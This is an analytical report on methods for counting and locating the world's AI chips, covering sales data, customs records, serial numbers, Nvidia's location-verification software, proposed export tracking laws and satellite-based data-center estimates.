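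Smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, may own most of it, and there are at least dozens of them. Nvidia attributes 15 percent of its 2025 data-center revenue to "sovereign AI," a loosely defined term for projects that build up a country's own AI capacity. Companies own many of these projects, even when governments promote them. Some of those companies are neoclouds, so adding the neocloud and sovereign totals would count some chips twice. Tesla is easier to place because it disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity in September 2025.

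Nvidia's sales to data-center customers outside the Hyperscale category reached $47.5 billion in the October 2026 quarter, up 195 percent in a year. That growth rate exaggerates the shift toward these customers, because their share was unusually low a year earlier. Their share has stayed between 44 and 50 percent since January 2026. Still, a register would need declarations from many small owners to cover this part of the market.

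AMD's known customers are more concentrated. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 50 percent of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024, Microsoft 30 percent and Oracle just over 10 percent. Epoch AI treats the figures for Meta and Microsoft as high-end estimates, since it would be unusual for two buyers to take 80 percent. For 2025, it estimates Meta's share at 30 to 60 percent. Epoch AI can assign AMD's Chinese sales more directly, because AMD disclosed $390 million of MI308X revenue from China. At $12,000 per chip, that is about 32,500 chips, but the revenue figure doesn't show which Chinese companies own them.

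### Customs records

Customs records can help show which country received the chips. Nearly all countries classify traded goods with the same six-digit codes, set by the Harmonized System, but none of these codes is specific to AI hardware.

| Code | Official category | AI hardware it may include | Other goods it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged chips not yet on a board | Phone and PC processors |
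| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Boards carrying AI chips | Ordinary computer boards |
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Servers | Ordinary servers and desktop computers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some add-in cards | Other add-in cards |

Taiwan's export data can show boards and servers leaving for the United States or for Mexico, where Taiwanese companies also assemble servers. Mexico's export data can show servers shipped to the United States, and US import data can show how much arrives from each country. Adding Taiwan's and Mexico's exports together can count the same board twice, because a board sent from Taiwan to a Mexican factory may later enter the United States inside a server.

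Estimating the number of chips in a shipment from its value is also difficult. At the rack prices given earlier, $1 billion of B200 racks would contain about 21,500 chips. An investigator who divided the same amount by the price of a single B200 would get about 27,000. If a fifth of the money had paid for ordinary servers and the rest for racks, the shipment would contain only about 17,000. Unit counts don't solve the problem either, because one imported unit could be a card with a single chip, a server with eight or a rack with 72.

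Import data may also include goods that don't stay in the country. For example, US import data could include the H200s that entered for testing before going on to China, so an investigator would have to subtract the later exports.

Researchers nevertheless used customs data to produce the earlier estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. US-headquartered customers accounted for 69 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. The two figures are close, but the first measures where the capacity is located and the second where the buyers are headquartered. These can differ because US companies also run data centers abroad and foreign companies can run them in the United States.

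Customs authorities hold individual declarations, which are more useful than the published totals. Each declaration names the importer and describes the goods, so an auditor could match it to an assembler's delivery record. The declaration would not show a later sale within the same country.

### Owner, operator and renter

Even accurate records can lead to double counting if they describe different relationships to the same chip. As with Anthropic's TPUs, a chip's legal owner, data-center operator and renter may all be different companies. At Stargate Abilene, a large campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips. The site belongs at least partly to Crusoe, a cloud and data-center company, and the investment firm Blue Owl. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 100,000 Blackwell chips by September 2025. If the owner, the operator and the renter each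 declared them, a register that added up the declarations would show 300,000.

Published datasets can create the same problem. Epoch AI has one dataset of chip owners and another that estimates the capacity five leading developers use. The second includes capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies in the first. Nvidia's AI cloud division reportedly runs on capacity rented from Oracle and neoclouds, so chips that Nvidia sold can also appear among those it uses.

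A register could avoid counting chips twice by adding up only the owners' declarations and using the renters' declarations as a check. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main providers. An auditor could compare the capacity OpenAI says it rents from each with what that company says it supplies. The comparison may have to use computing capacity instead of individual chips, because a cloud customer doesn't always know which machines it is using.

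The register would still need rules for some cases. Colossus 2, a data center near Memphis, belongs jointly to xAI and outside investors, but Epoch AI assigns all its chips to xAI for simplicity. Since xAI has merged with SpaceX, two lists could also record the same chips under different company names. Accounting rules can put leased chips on the user's balance sheet while the leasing company keeps legal title, so a rule would have to specify which of the two should declare them.

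## Serial numbers and device records

An auditor can settle questions like the one about the H200s in Hong Kong by matching lists of serial numbers, which shows whether two records cover the same chips and, if not, which chips are missing. Totals alone can't show this, since two records with the same total may list different chips.

### The identifiers in an AI server

An AI server carries several identifiers, which different companies assign at different stages.

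| Identifier | Where it is | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Die identity | Fuses inside the silicon | Test equipment, or software if the designer allows it |
| Package marking | Surface of the finished chip | By eye, usually after removing the heat sink |
| Board serial number | Label on the board and memory on it | By eye or with software |
| Device identifier | Reported by the chip's driver | With software only |
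| Server or rack serial number | Label on the chassis | By eye or through the server's management controller |

A factory writes a die's identity by permanently blowing fuses, so later owners can't easily change it. The Linux driver code for Nvidia's Tegra processors, which go into small devices, lists separate fuses for the plant, the wafer lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates on the wafer, so the identity can be traced to the foundry. Nvidia's data-center chips probably carry something similar, but that is an inference from Tegra.

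The H100 also has a cryptographic identity. Nvidia engineers Dhanuskodi, Guha, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Creating the First Confidential GPUs* that each H100 has its own private key in its fuses. Nvidia issues a matching certificate, so a chip can prove it is genuine by signing a message. This identity is harder to copy than a serial number on a label, because copying it requires extracting the key from the silicon.

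The board serial number and the device identifier are better documented. Nvidia's drivers include a command-line tool, nvidia-smi, that reports both. According to its documentation, the serial number matches the one on the board's label, but the device identifier, or UUID, doesn't appear on any label. On some newer rack systems, the tool can also report the chassis serial number and the tray's position. AMD's equivalent, AMD SMI, reports separate serial numbers for the chip and the board. Dell gives each server a Service Tag, which its support staff use to look up the machine.

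### From wafer lot to server

A manufacturer could link these identifiers in five steps:

1. The foundry records the lot, wafer and position of each good die.
2. The packaging plant records which dies went into each package.
3. The board maker records which packages it mounted on each board.
4. The server assembler records which boards it installed in each server.
5. The assembler's shipping department records the buyer and delivery address of each server.

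Outsiders can check only part of this chain. On a working Nvidia server, they can read the device identifiers and board serial numbers together, and sometimes the chassis number too. They have to infer that the foundry, the packaging plant and Nvidia kept records of the earlier links. This is likely for the H100, because Nvidia had to match each chip to a key before it could issue the certificate. Assemblers probably also know which boards they installed, since they have to handle warranty claims, but each may keep these records in a different form and for a different length of time.

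One item can be linked to several others. A Blackwell package contains two dies, so it may have two die identities. Nvidia's GB200 board carries two Blackwell packages and a CPU, so counting boards would give half the real number of AI chips. Repairs also make links out of date. If a technician replaces one of a server's eight H100s, the assembler's original list is wrong for that server, and the removed chip may be repaired and installed in another server. A register would need an entry for each package, linked to its current board and server, and a record of every change.

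### What manufacturers learn after the sale

Warranty returns can show where a chip was years after its sale, but only if it fails. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 language models, describes a 54-day run on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs interrupted the run 148 times, and faults in their memory interrupted it 72 times. At that rate, about 9 percent of the chips would go back to the manufacturer in a year if each fault led to the return of a different chip. The true share is probably lower, because a restart fixes some faults. The return address may also belong to an assembler or a repair depot, and chips disappear from these records once their warranties expire.

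Support contracts cover working machines as well as broken ones, and the server maker needs to know which machines a contract covers and where to send a technician. Dell also asks buyers of used servers to transfer the Service Tag to their name, which can reveal a resale. However, some owners do their own repairs or let their contracts lapse, and owners who aren't supposed to have the chips have good reason not to ask for help.

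Firmware downloads are weaker evidence. A download log can show the account and internet address that requested a file, but an operator can download one file and install it on thousands of servers. The internet address may belong to an office far from the data center. Nvidia also lets anyone download many of its drivers without an account.

### Estimating production from serial numbers

An investigator who can see only a few devices may still be able to estimate from their serial numbers how many exist. During the Second World War, Allied economists used the serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate production. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) compares their estimates with German records. For August 1942, the economists estimated 327 tanks, and the German records showed 342. The conventional intelligence estimate was 1,550.

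If m is the highest serial number observed and k is the number of devices observed, the estimated total is:

N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

Suppose an investigator sees 20 serial numbers and the highest is 9,500:

N = 9,500 × (1 + 1/20) − 1 = 9,974

The formula assumes that serial numbers start at 1 and have no gaps, and that every device is equally likely to turn up in the sample. Below 9,500, the highest number in the sample, there are 9,480 numbers the investigator hasn't seen, or an average of 474 before each observed number. The formula therefore estimates that another 474 lie above 9,500.

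If the assumptions hold, 20 observations give a fairly good estimate, with a standard error of about 475, or 5 percent. The total is unlikely to be much above 11,000, because 20 random numbers from a larger range would all be 9,500 or lower less than 5 percent of the time.

The assumptions probably don't hold for AI chips, because many manufacturers put codes for the factory or date into their serial numbers. Suppose 26400950 means the 950th board made in week 40 of 2026. If it were the highest of 20 serial numbers, an investigator who put it into the formula as an ordinary number would estimate 27.7 million boards. Someone who knew the code could apply the formula to each week separately, but with only two observations a week, each weekly estimate would have a standard error of about 35 percent.

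The formula doesn't work if the serial numbers are random. The highest of 20 random numbers between 1 and 1 billion averages about 950 million, whether the factory made 10,000 devices or 10 million. Nvidia's documentation describes its board serial numbers only as unique and permanent, so an investigator can't assume they run in sequence.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. Twenty chips from one data center may all have come in the same delivery, so their serial numbers would not reflect later production. Even a perfect estimate would include chips that owners have since scrapped. The formula is therefore most useful for checking a manufacturer that uses sequential numbers and has explained how it assigns them. Random serial numbers work as well as sequential ones for matching lists.

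### Nvidia's location software

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's software for monitoring large numbers of its data-center chips. Nvidia originally presented it as an optional service that customers would install themselves, mainly to reduce breakdowns and save power. A small program that the operator installs on each server sends data to Nvidia's cloud. TechSpot reports that a dashboard uses this data to show the physical location of the chips in operation, grouped by site and server.

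The software can also check that a chip is genuine. According to NVIDIA, the program on the server collects measurements of the chip's configuration, and the chip signs them with its own certificate. A remote service then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. Operators can run this check daily or whenever they want. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, even though the H100 has its own key. Fleet Intelligence can therefore list the roughly 4 million Hopper chips sold outside China but can't verify them this way.

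A genuine chip could still be in the wrong place. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia's software would estimate location from the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. This works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond:

Maximum distance = 300 kilometers × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore at its nearest point. A slow answer is less informative, because it could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. For Scher and Thiergart, the main security problem is protecting the chip's private key. If someone extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could answer on behalf of a chip in China.

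On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software so they could verify their chips' identity and location for US government audits. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is little more than the number it sold each week in late 2025, and about 1.4 percent of the Hopper and Blackwell chips it had sold outside China by October 2025.

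The requirement will raise that share, but it doesn't cover the hyperscalers, which own around 60 percent of Nvidia's computing capacity, or any neocloud based in the United States. It is also unclear how Nvidia will enforce the requirement. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed procedures or penalties for customers that don't comply. Some customers may cooperate because they want more chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia who said he would gladly adopt the software if it helped his customers get approval to buy.

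### Proposals for a registry

Researchers proposed registries of individual chips several years before Nvidia offered this software. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit suggested a directory of chip owners that companies would update whenever a chip changed hands, as part of a system for checking who trains large AI models. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a narrower registry of exported chips in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The US government would keep the registry and inspect a random sample of the chips.

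A registry of this kind depends on owners to report when they move or sell a chip. Brass and Aarne (2024) looked for a way to check such reports remotely in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank. They recommended measuring response times, as in the Singapore example, and thought some existing chips could support this after a firmware update.

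### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for the last half century.

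In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

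The most detailed recent text of the Act is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which a congressman proposed in June as an addition to the defense bill. Eastland's sources said the Act had changed little in the final negotiations, but the final wording could still differ from this version.

Huizenga's text gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Regular audits at the customer's site would count even without location software, as would periodic statements from a trusted company that all its chips were accounted for. The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and could waive the requirements if they put US companies at too great a disadvantage.

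The text would also allow the department to keep a record of the location and current user of each chip, which would be close to a registry, but optional. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be mandatory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. Rehman, who has no legal training, also points out that the original bill gave the department only 180 days to introduce the first mechanisms. Another duty has become weaker since March. The committee's version said the final rule must require reports to the department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, but under Huizenga's version the rule may leave this requirement out.

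Even a complete record under this Act would leave out most AI chips, because the requirements don't apply to chips in the United States. By the customs-based estimate given earlier, only about 18 percent of the capacity sold since 2022 ended up outside the United States and China. The Act also doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or any physical change to the chips for location checks. A government that wanted to stop the recorded chips from running would need another law and a different technical method.

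### What reaches chips already sold

Most of these measures work best for new chips.

| Measure | New chips | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Required for neoclouds outside the US | Can list Hopper and later chips, but verifies only Blackwell and later |
| Chip Security Act mechanisms | Required for exports once the rule takes effect | Required only if a company re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country |
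| Commerce Department's optional record | Can include location and user | Coverage depends on how the department reads the law |
| November 2026 remote-access rule | Requires licenses for exports to five countries | Requires licenses for some data centers that serve Chinese companies |

Huizenga's text is ambiguous about whether the optional record covers past exports. It lets the department verify the owner and location of any covered chip that "has been exported," which could include chips sold years ago. But the clause that lets the department demand information for the record refers to chips "being exported," so companies could argue that they don't have to report older sales. If Congress passes the Act in December 2026 and the department takes the full year, companies will export chips for another year without the required mechanisms.

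The remote-access rule already applies to some installed chips. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they couldn't import. Martin reports that companies now need a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that overseas data centers also need a license if they supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. The US government calculates these points by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027. The government could learn from their license applications about chips it had no record of,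 but only at sites with large Chinese customers.

Owners can already read serial numbers with nvidia-smi or from the labels, so a first list wouldn't require new software. An authority could ask Nvidia for the serial number of every board it had shipped and ask owners for the numbers of the boards they have. Suppose Nvidia listed 1 million boards and owners declared 960,000, of which 955,000 matched Nvidia's list. The totals alone would suggest that 40,000 boards were missing. Matching would show that 45,000 were missing and that owners had declared 5,000 serial numbers that weren't on Nvidia's list, perhaps because of typing errors. Nvidia should know the model, shipping date and first buyer of each missing board, so an auditor would know where to start asking.

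A declared serial number doesn't prove that the owner has the chip, since smugglers have falsified labels. A reply signed with the chip's own key would be better evidence. For chips that can't sign a reply, Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor that reports the location. They think one tamper-resistant design could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of development and testing, but somebody would still have to find each server and install the processor.

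Nvidia could use its control over supply to get the serial numbers of older chips. Faisal cites a report that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for their customer lists before allocating them any chips. It could also ask for a list of the chips they already own, though this would put little pressure on owners who don't plan to buy more from Nvidia.

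## What cloud providers and data centers reveal

A count can also start where the chips are installed. Companies and local authorities publish much more about a data center's power than about its chips, and an investigator can convert one into the other:

Chips = power for computing equipment ÷ power needed per chip

The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the power used by the server, the network and other computing equipment. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a data center needs about twice that to run one. If the power figure is for a single site, the calculation also shows where the chips are.

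### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the best company to test this on because it has published both its power and its number of GPUs. CoreWeave's *Prospectus* gives more than 250,000 GPUs and more than 360 megawatts (MW) of active power at the end of 2024, spread over 32 data centers. A year earlier it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW. Epoch AI uses the difference between the two years to work out the power per GPU:

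(360 MW − 70 MW) ÷ (250,000 − 53,000) = 290 MW ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 watts

Nearly all the GPUs that CoreWeave added in 2024 were H100s or H200s, which have the same rated power, so 1,472 watts is a reasonable figure for either. Server specifications give almost the same figure. An H100 server needs 1,275 watts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which makes 1,454 watts. The match also supports Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave's power figures leave out cooling.

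For 2025 CoreWeave reported its power every quarter but not its GPU count.

| End of quarter, 2025 | Active power | Added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | 420 MW | 60 MW |
| Second | 470 MW | 50 MW |
| Third | 590 MW | 120 MW |
| Fourth | 850 MW | 260 MW |

Dividing the year's 490 MW by 1,472 watts gives 333,000 new GPUs, which is too many because CoreWeave was by then installing Blackwells, which need more power. Epoch AI estimates 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300, from the specifications of complete racks. It assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling outside China, and that the delay between sale and installation fell from about a quarter at the start of the year to about five weeks by the end. These corrections lower the estimate to about 247,000 GPUs added in 2025, with 497,000 running at the end of the year.

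An investigator who treated all the new GPUs as H100s would overestimate their number by 35 percent. They would also underestimate the GPUs' computing capacity by more than a third, because Blackwells do more work per watt.

CoreWeave probably also had GPUs in storage at the end of the year, waiting for power. Epoch AI expected the company to add 145 to 200 MW in the first quarter of 2026 and assumed that it had already bought the GPUs for about 40 percent of that. At the midpoint, this is 69 MW, or about 31,000 Blackwells, which brings the total to 528,000. Epoch AI's own total is about 520,000, with a 90 percent interval of 507,000 to 534,000. It also puts the stored GPUs at 79,000, which doesn't fit that total and looks like the number for all of the quarter's added power instead of 40 percent of it.

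### The revenue check

Epoch AI tests its estimate by calculating how much revenue CoreWeave's GPUs should have generated. It assumes rents of $2 an hour for an H100 or H200 and $3 for a Blackwell, with customers paying for 80 percent of the hours. The result is $4.93 billion for 2025. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives actual revenue of $5.1 billion, about 3 percent more.

This is a weaker test of the 2025 estimate than it appears. The 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed would have earned about $3.5 billion of the $4.93 billion:

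250,000 × 8,760 hours × 80 percent × $2 = $3.5 billion

Only the other $1.4 billion depends on the GPUs added during the year, and more than half of the new power arrived in the last quarter, too late to earn much that year. If Epoch AI's number of added GPUs were wrong by 20 percent, expected revenue would change by only about 6 percent. A rent of $2.10 instead of $2 for the older GPUs would close the gap between expected and actual revenue. The check also can't detect GPUs in storage, so it tests the 497,000 figure and not the 520,000.

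Another uncertainty is that CoreWeave counts a site as a data center once it is receiving power, which may be before all its GPUs are running. If a fifth of the power added in the last quarter of 2025 was not yet supplying working GPUs, the number of GPUs running would be about 24,000 lower.

The same method can give a more recent count. CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of active power on September 30, double the amount at the start of the year. The extra 850 megawatts would run about 409,000 B200s or 376,000 B300s, bringing the company's total to roughly 870,000 to 910,000 GPUs. CoreWeave has also installed its first racks of Rubin chips. If these each need more power than a B300, the total would be slightly lower.

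None of these totals shows how many GPUs are at each site. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave had 43 data centers in six countries, averaging 20 MW each. An average site could power about 9,000 B300s or 13,000 H100s.

### Finding and measuring a site from outside

Most owners of AI chips publish less than CoreWeave does, so Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project estimates the power of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Images taken over time show when workers cleared the land, put on the roof and installed the cooling. Drone footage, including thermal images, can help show whether the site is running.

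Permits give details that an image can't show. A data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application may also include blueprints, an address and the owner's name. Developers often buy enough backup capacity to run the whole site at peak load, but some of the largest AI data centers have much less, so an estimate of peak power based only on the generators can be too low.

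A power connection limits how much a site can draw from the grid, while an electricity bill shows how much it used. AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so a site that averages 70 MW would have a capacity of 88 to 117 MW. If cooling and other overheads added 40 percent to the power for computing, the site could hold 42,000 to 57,000 H100s. Estimates for a site with its own gas turbines would also require fuel records, since the grid connection would show only part of its supply.

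### From fans to chips

The most unusual part of Epoch AI's method uses the visible cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity of a building is a rough guide to the power of the computers inside. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that it could estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. It then applies two formulas:

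Computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Chips = computing power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × other computing overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW under standard conversions.

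Estimating the number of chips also requires knowing their type. When Epoch AI has no direct evidence of the type, it uses its own estimates of which chips the owner had bought by then and assumes they took a quarter to install. The site counts therefore depend partly on the sales counts, so agreement between the two supports the power estimate but not the mix of chips.

The mix of chips at a site can affect its computing capacity more than its power does. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (updated in September 2026) estimates that the site has 237 MW of power for computing and 199,000 H100-equivalents, using four models of TPU. If all the chips were TPU v7s, at 960 watts each and with a combined overhead factor of 1.74, the same power would run about 142,000 of them, or 326,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the site's power to grow by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028 and its computing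 capacity to grow 4.5-fold.

The largest sites show the same problem.

| Site | Chip owner | Computing power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1,210 |

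New Carlisle, part of Project Rainier, runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, while the other four sites mostly use Nvidia's. An investigator who applied Abilene's ratio to New Carlisle would overestimate its capacity by more than half.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW, or 34,000 to 67,000 B200s. One site in five would fall outside that range, and a mistake about the type of chip would add further error.

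The cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures Epoch AI had for some sites, such as those based on a known number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same comparisons, so it may be less accurate at new sites. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's estimate.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI's cooling model can't handle Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious external fans even though one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

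Combining several kinds of evidence works better. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, based on sources including the cooling units and reported chip counts. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Other researchers may find such work difficult to reproduce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images, while SemiAnalysis sells its data-center model to companies without making it public.

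### How much of the world stock has a known site

On December 3, 2026, the data centers in Epoch AI's database held an estimated 46 percent of the world's installed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage was about 15 percent when the project began with 13 large US data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Since September 2026, the database has grown from 86 sites to 99, but the world's capacity has also grown, so coverage has risen only from 44 percent to 46 percent.

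The interval is wide because the estimates for the sites and for the world total are both uncertain. Even at its upper end, a fifth of the capacity would have no known location.

Much of the missing capacity could be in smaller buildings. The 99 sites average about 160 MW of computing power, eight times CoreWeave's average at the end of 2025. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and warns that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of capacity. It also has more difficulty studying countries where local governments don't publish permits.

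A site count can still test an estimate of what a company owns. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025, and that Abilene, Oracle's largest site, had about 250,000 of them by September. Half is a plausible share for the largest site. If Abilene had held 600,000, the ownership estimate would have been too low. For xAI, Epoch AI instead bases its ownership estimate mainly on the site counts for the two Colossus sites, which had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. This method tends to underestimate ownership at any given date, because a company owns its chips for some time before they start running.

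### Capital spending and company accounts

A company's accounts cover all its sites, large and small, but they report spending rather than chip counts. The hyperscalers publish their capital spending every quarter without saying how much went to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Dividing a company's total capital spending by the price of a chip would therefore greatly overstate the number of chips.

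CoreWeave's budget shows how uncertain a chip count based on spending can be. The company expected to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026. At Epoch AI's rate, $38 billion spent entirely on computing equipment would pay for nearly 1.5 GW, enough for about 650,000 B300s. But CoreWeave expected its active power to grow by only about 1 GW, enough for about 440,000 B300s, which would cost about $26 billion at the same rate. The remaining $12 billion may have been for buildings, higher prices or equipment that CoreWeave won't install until 2027, and the total doesn't show which.

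Even a spending figure for a single site can be hard to interpret. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for Abilene, or $100,000 each. Epoch AI says a GB200 rack usually costs less than $50,000 per GPU, so 400,000 should have cost about $20 billion. It suggests that the $40 billion included a later expansion or other costs. The price would also make sense if the newspaper meant 400,000 GB200 boards with two chips each, but Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean single chips.

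Because of depreciation, the value of a company's equipment in its accounts is a poor guide to how many chips it has. A company that buys 10,000 chips for $300 million and spreads the cost evenly over six years will value them at $150 million after three. Dividing that by the original price of $30,000 per chip gives 5,000 chips, though all 10,000 may still be running. After six years, the chips would have no value in the accounts. An auditor should start from the original cost of all the equipment and subtract only the original cost of what the company has sold or scrapped.

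### Asset registers, leases and loans

A company's internal asset register is much more useful than its published accounts. The company needs the register to calculate depreciation and track its equipment, and each entry would normally give an item's description, purchase date, cost and location. Published accounts combine thousands of these entries into a few totals, which removes the chip models and addresses. An auditor with the register could list the exact sites without satellite images or power estimates.

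The auditor would still have to check what each entry means. An entry might cover a single server or a whole delivery, and it might still list the old address after the equipment moved. Fully depreciated machines should stay on the list until the company disposes of them. A separate list that technicians use to find and repair machines may be more up to date, so comparing the two would help.

When a company leases a data center, as Oracle and CoreWeave do, the address and power capacity may appear in the landlord's records while the chips appear in the tenant's. The landlord knows how much power the tenant has contracted for but may not know what is in the racks. If the tenant also leases the chips, the auditor would need the leasing company's records too.

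Lenders may also have useful lists of GPUs. In a summary of CoreWeave's debts, Lockwood describes several loans secured on GPUs that the company bought for particular customer contracts, including an $8.5 billion loan for a single contract. A lender has good reason to record which GPUs it can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. These records wouldn't cover everything, because CoreWeave had also borrowed $16.6 billion by June 2026 through bonds that aren't backed by specific equipment.

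### What governments ask data centers to report

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report large AI computing clusters every quarter. For machines connected by a very fast network, the threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. At the end of 2024 CoreWeave's average data center had fewer than 8,000 GPUs, so most of its sites would probably have been exempt. The proposal was meant to carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which called for reports of each cluster's location and total computing power but not its number of chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

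The European Union's scheme covers much smaller sites. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power, enough for about 340 H100s, have to report to a European database every year. Operators give the site's name, location, owner, installed computing power, energy and water use, and a general measure of server capacity. They do not report the number or model of AI chips.

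An authority with access to the individual reports could use them as a list of sites to ask about, and could use the power figures to set a rough upper limit on the number of chips at each site. It couldn't work out the actual number, because the scheme doesn't separate AI servers from ordinary ones. The regulation keeps the data for individual sites confidential, so the public sees only combined figures.

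The US remote-access rule of November 2026 measures data centers by processing performance instead of chips, and it only covers sites abroad.

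## Chips diverted from their recorded buyers

A sales record shows who received a chip, but not whether that company still has it. Suppose a server assembler delivers 1,000 chips to a cloud company in Singapore, which then ships 300 of them to somebody else. Nvidia's sales figures, the assembler's delivery record and the customs declaration would all be correct and agree with one another. A register built from these records would have the right total number of chips, but would list 300 of them under the wrong owner and address.

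### Smuggling, resale and renting

Recorded buyers can lawfully resell their chips. A company that upgrades its data center may sell the old servers to another company in the same country. The sale normally requires no export license, and neither company has to tell Nvidia. Prosecutors and reporters have little reason to investigate lawful resale, so there is much less public evidence about it than about smuggling.

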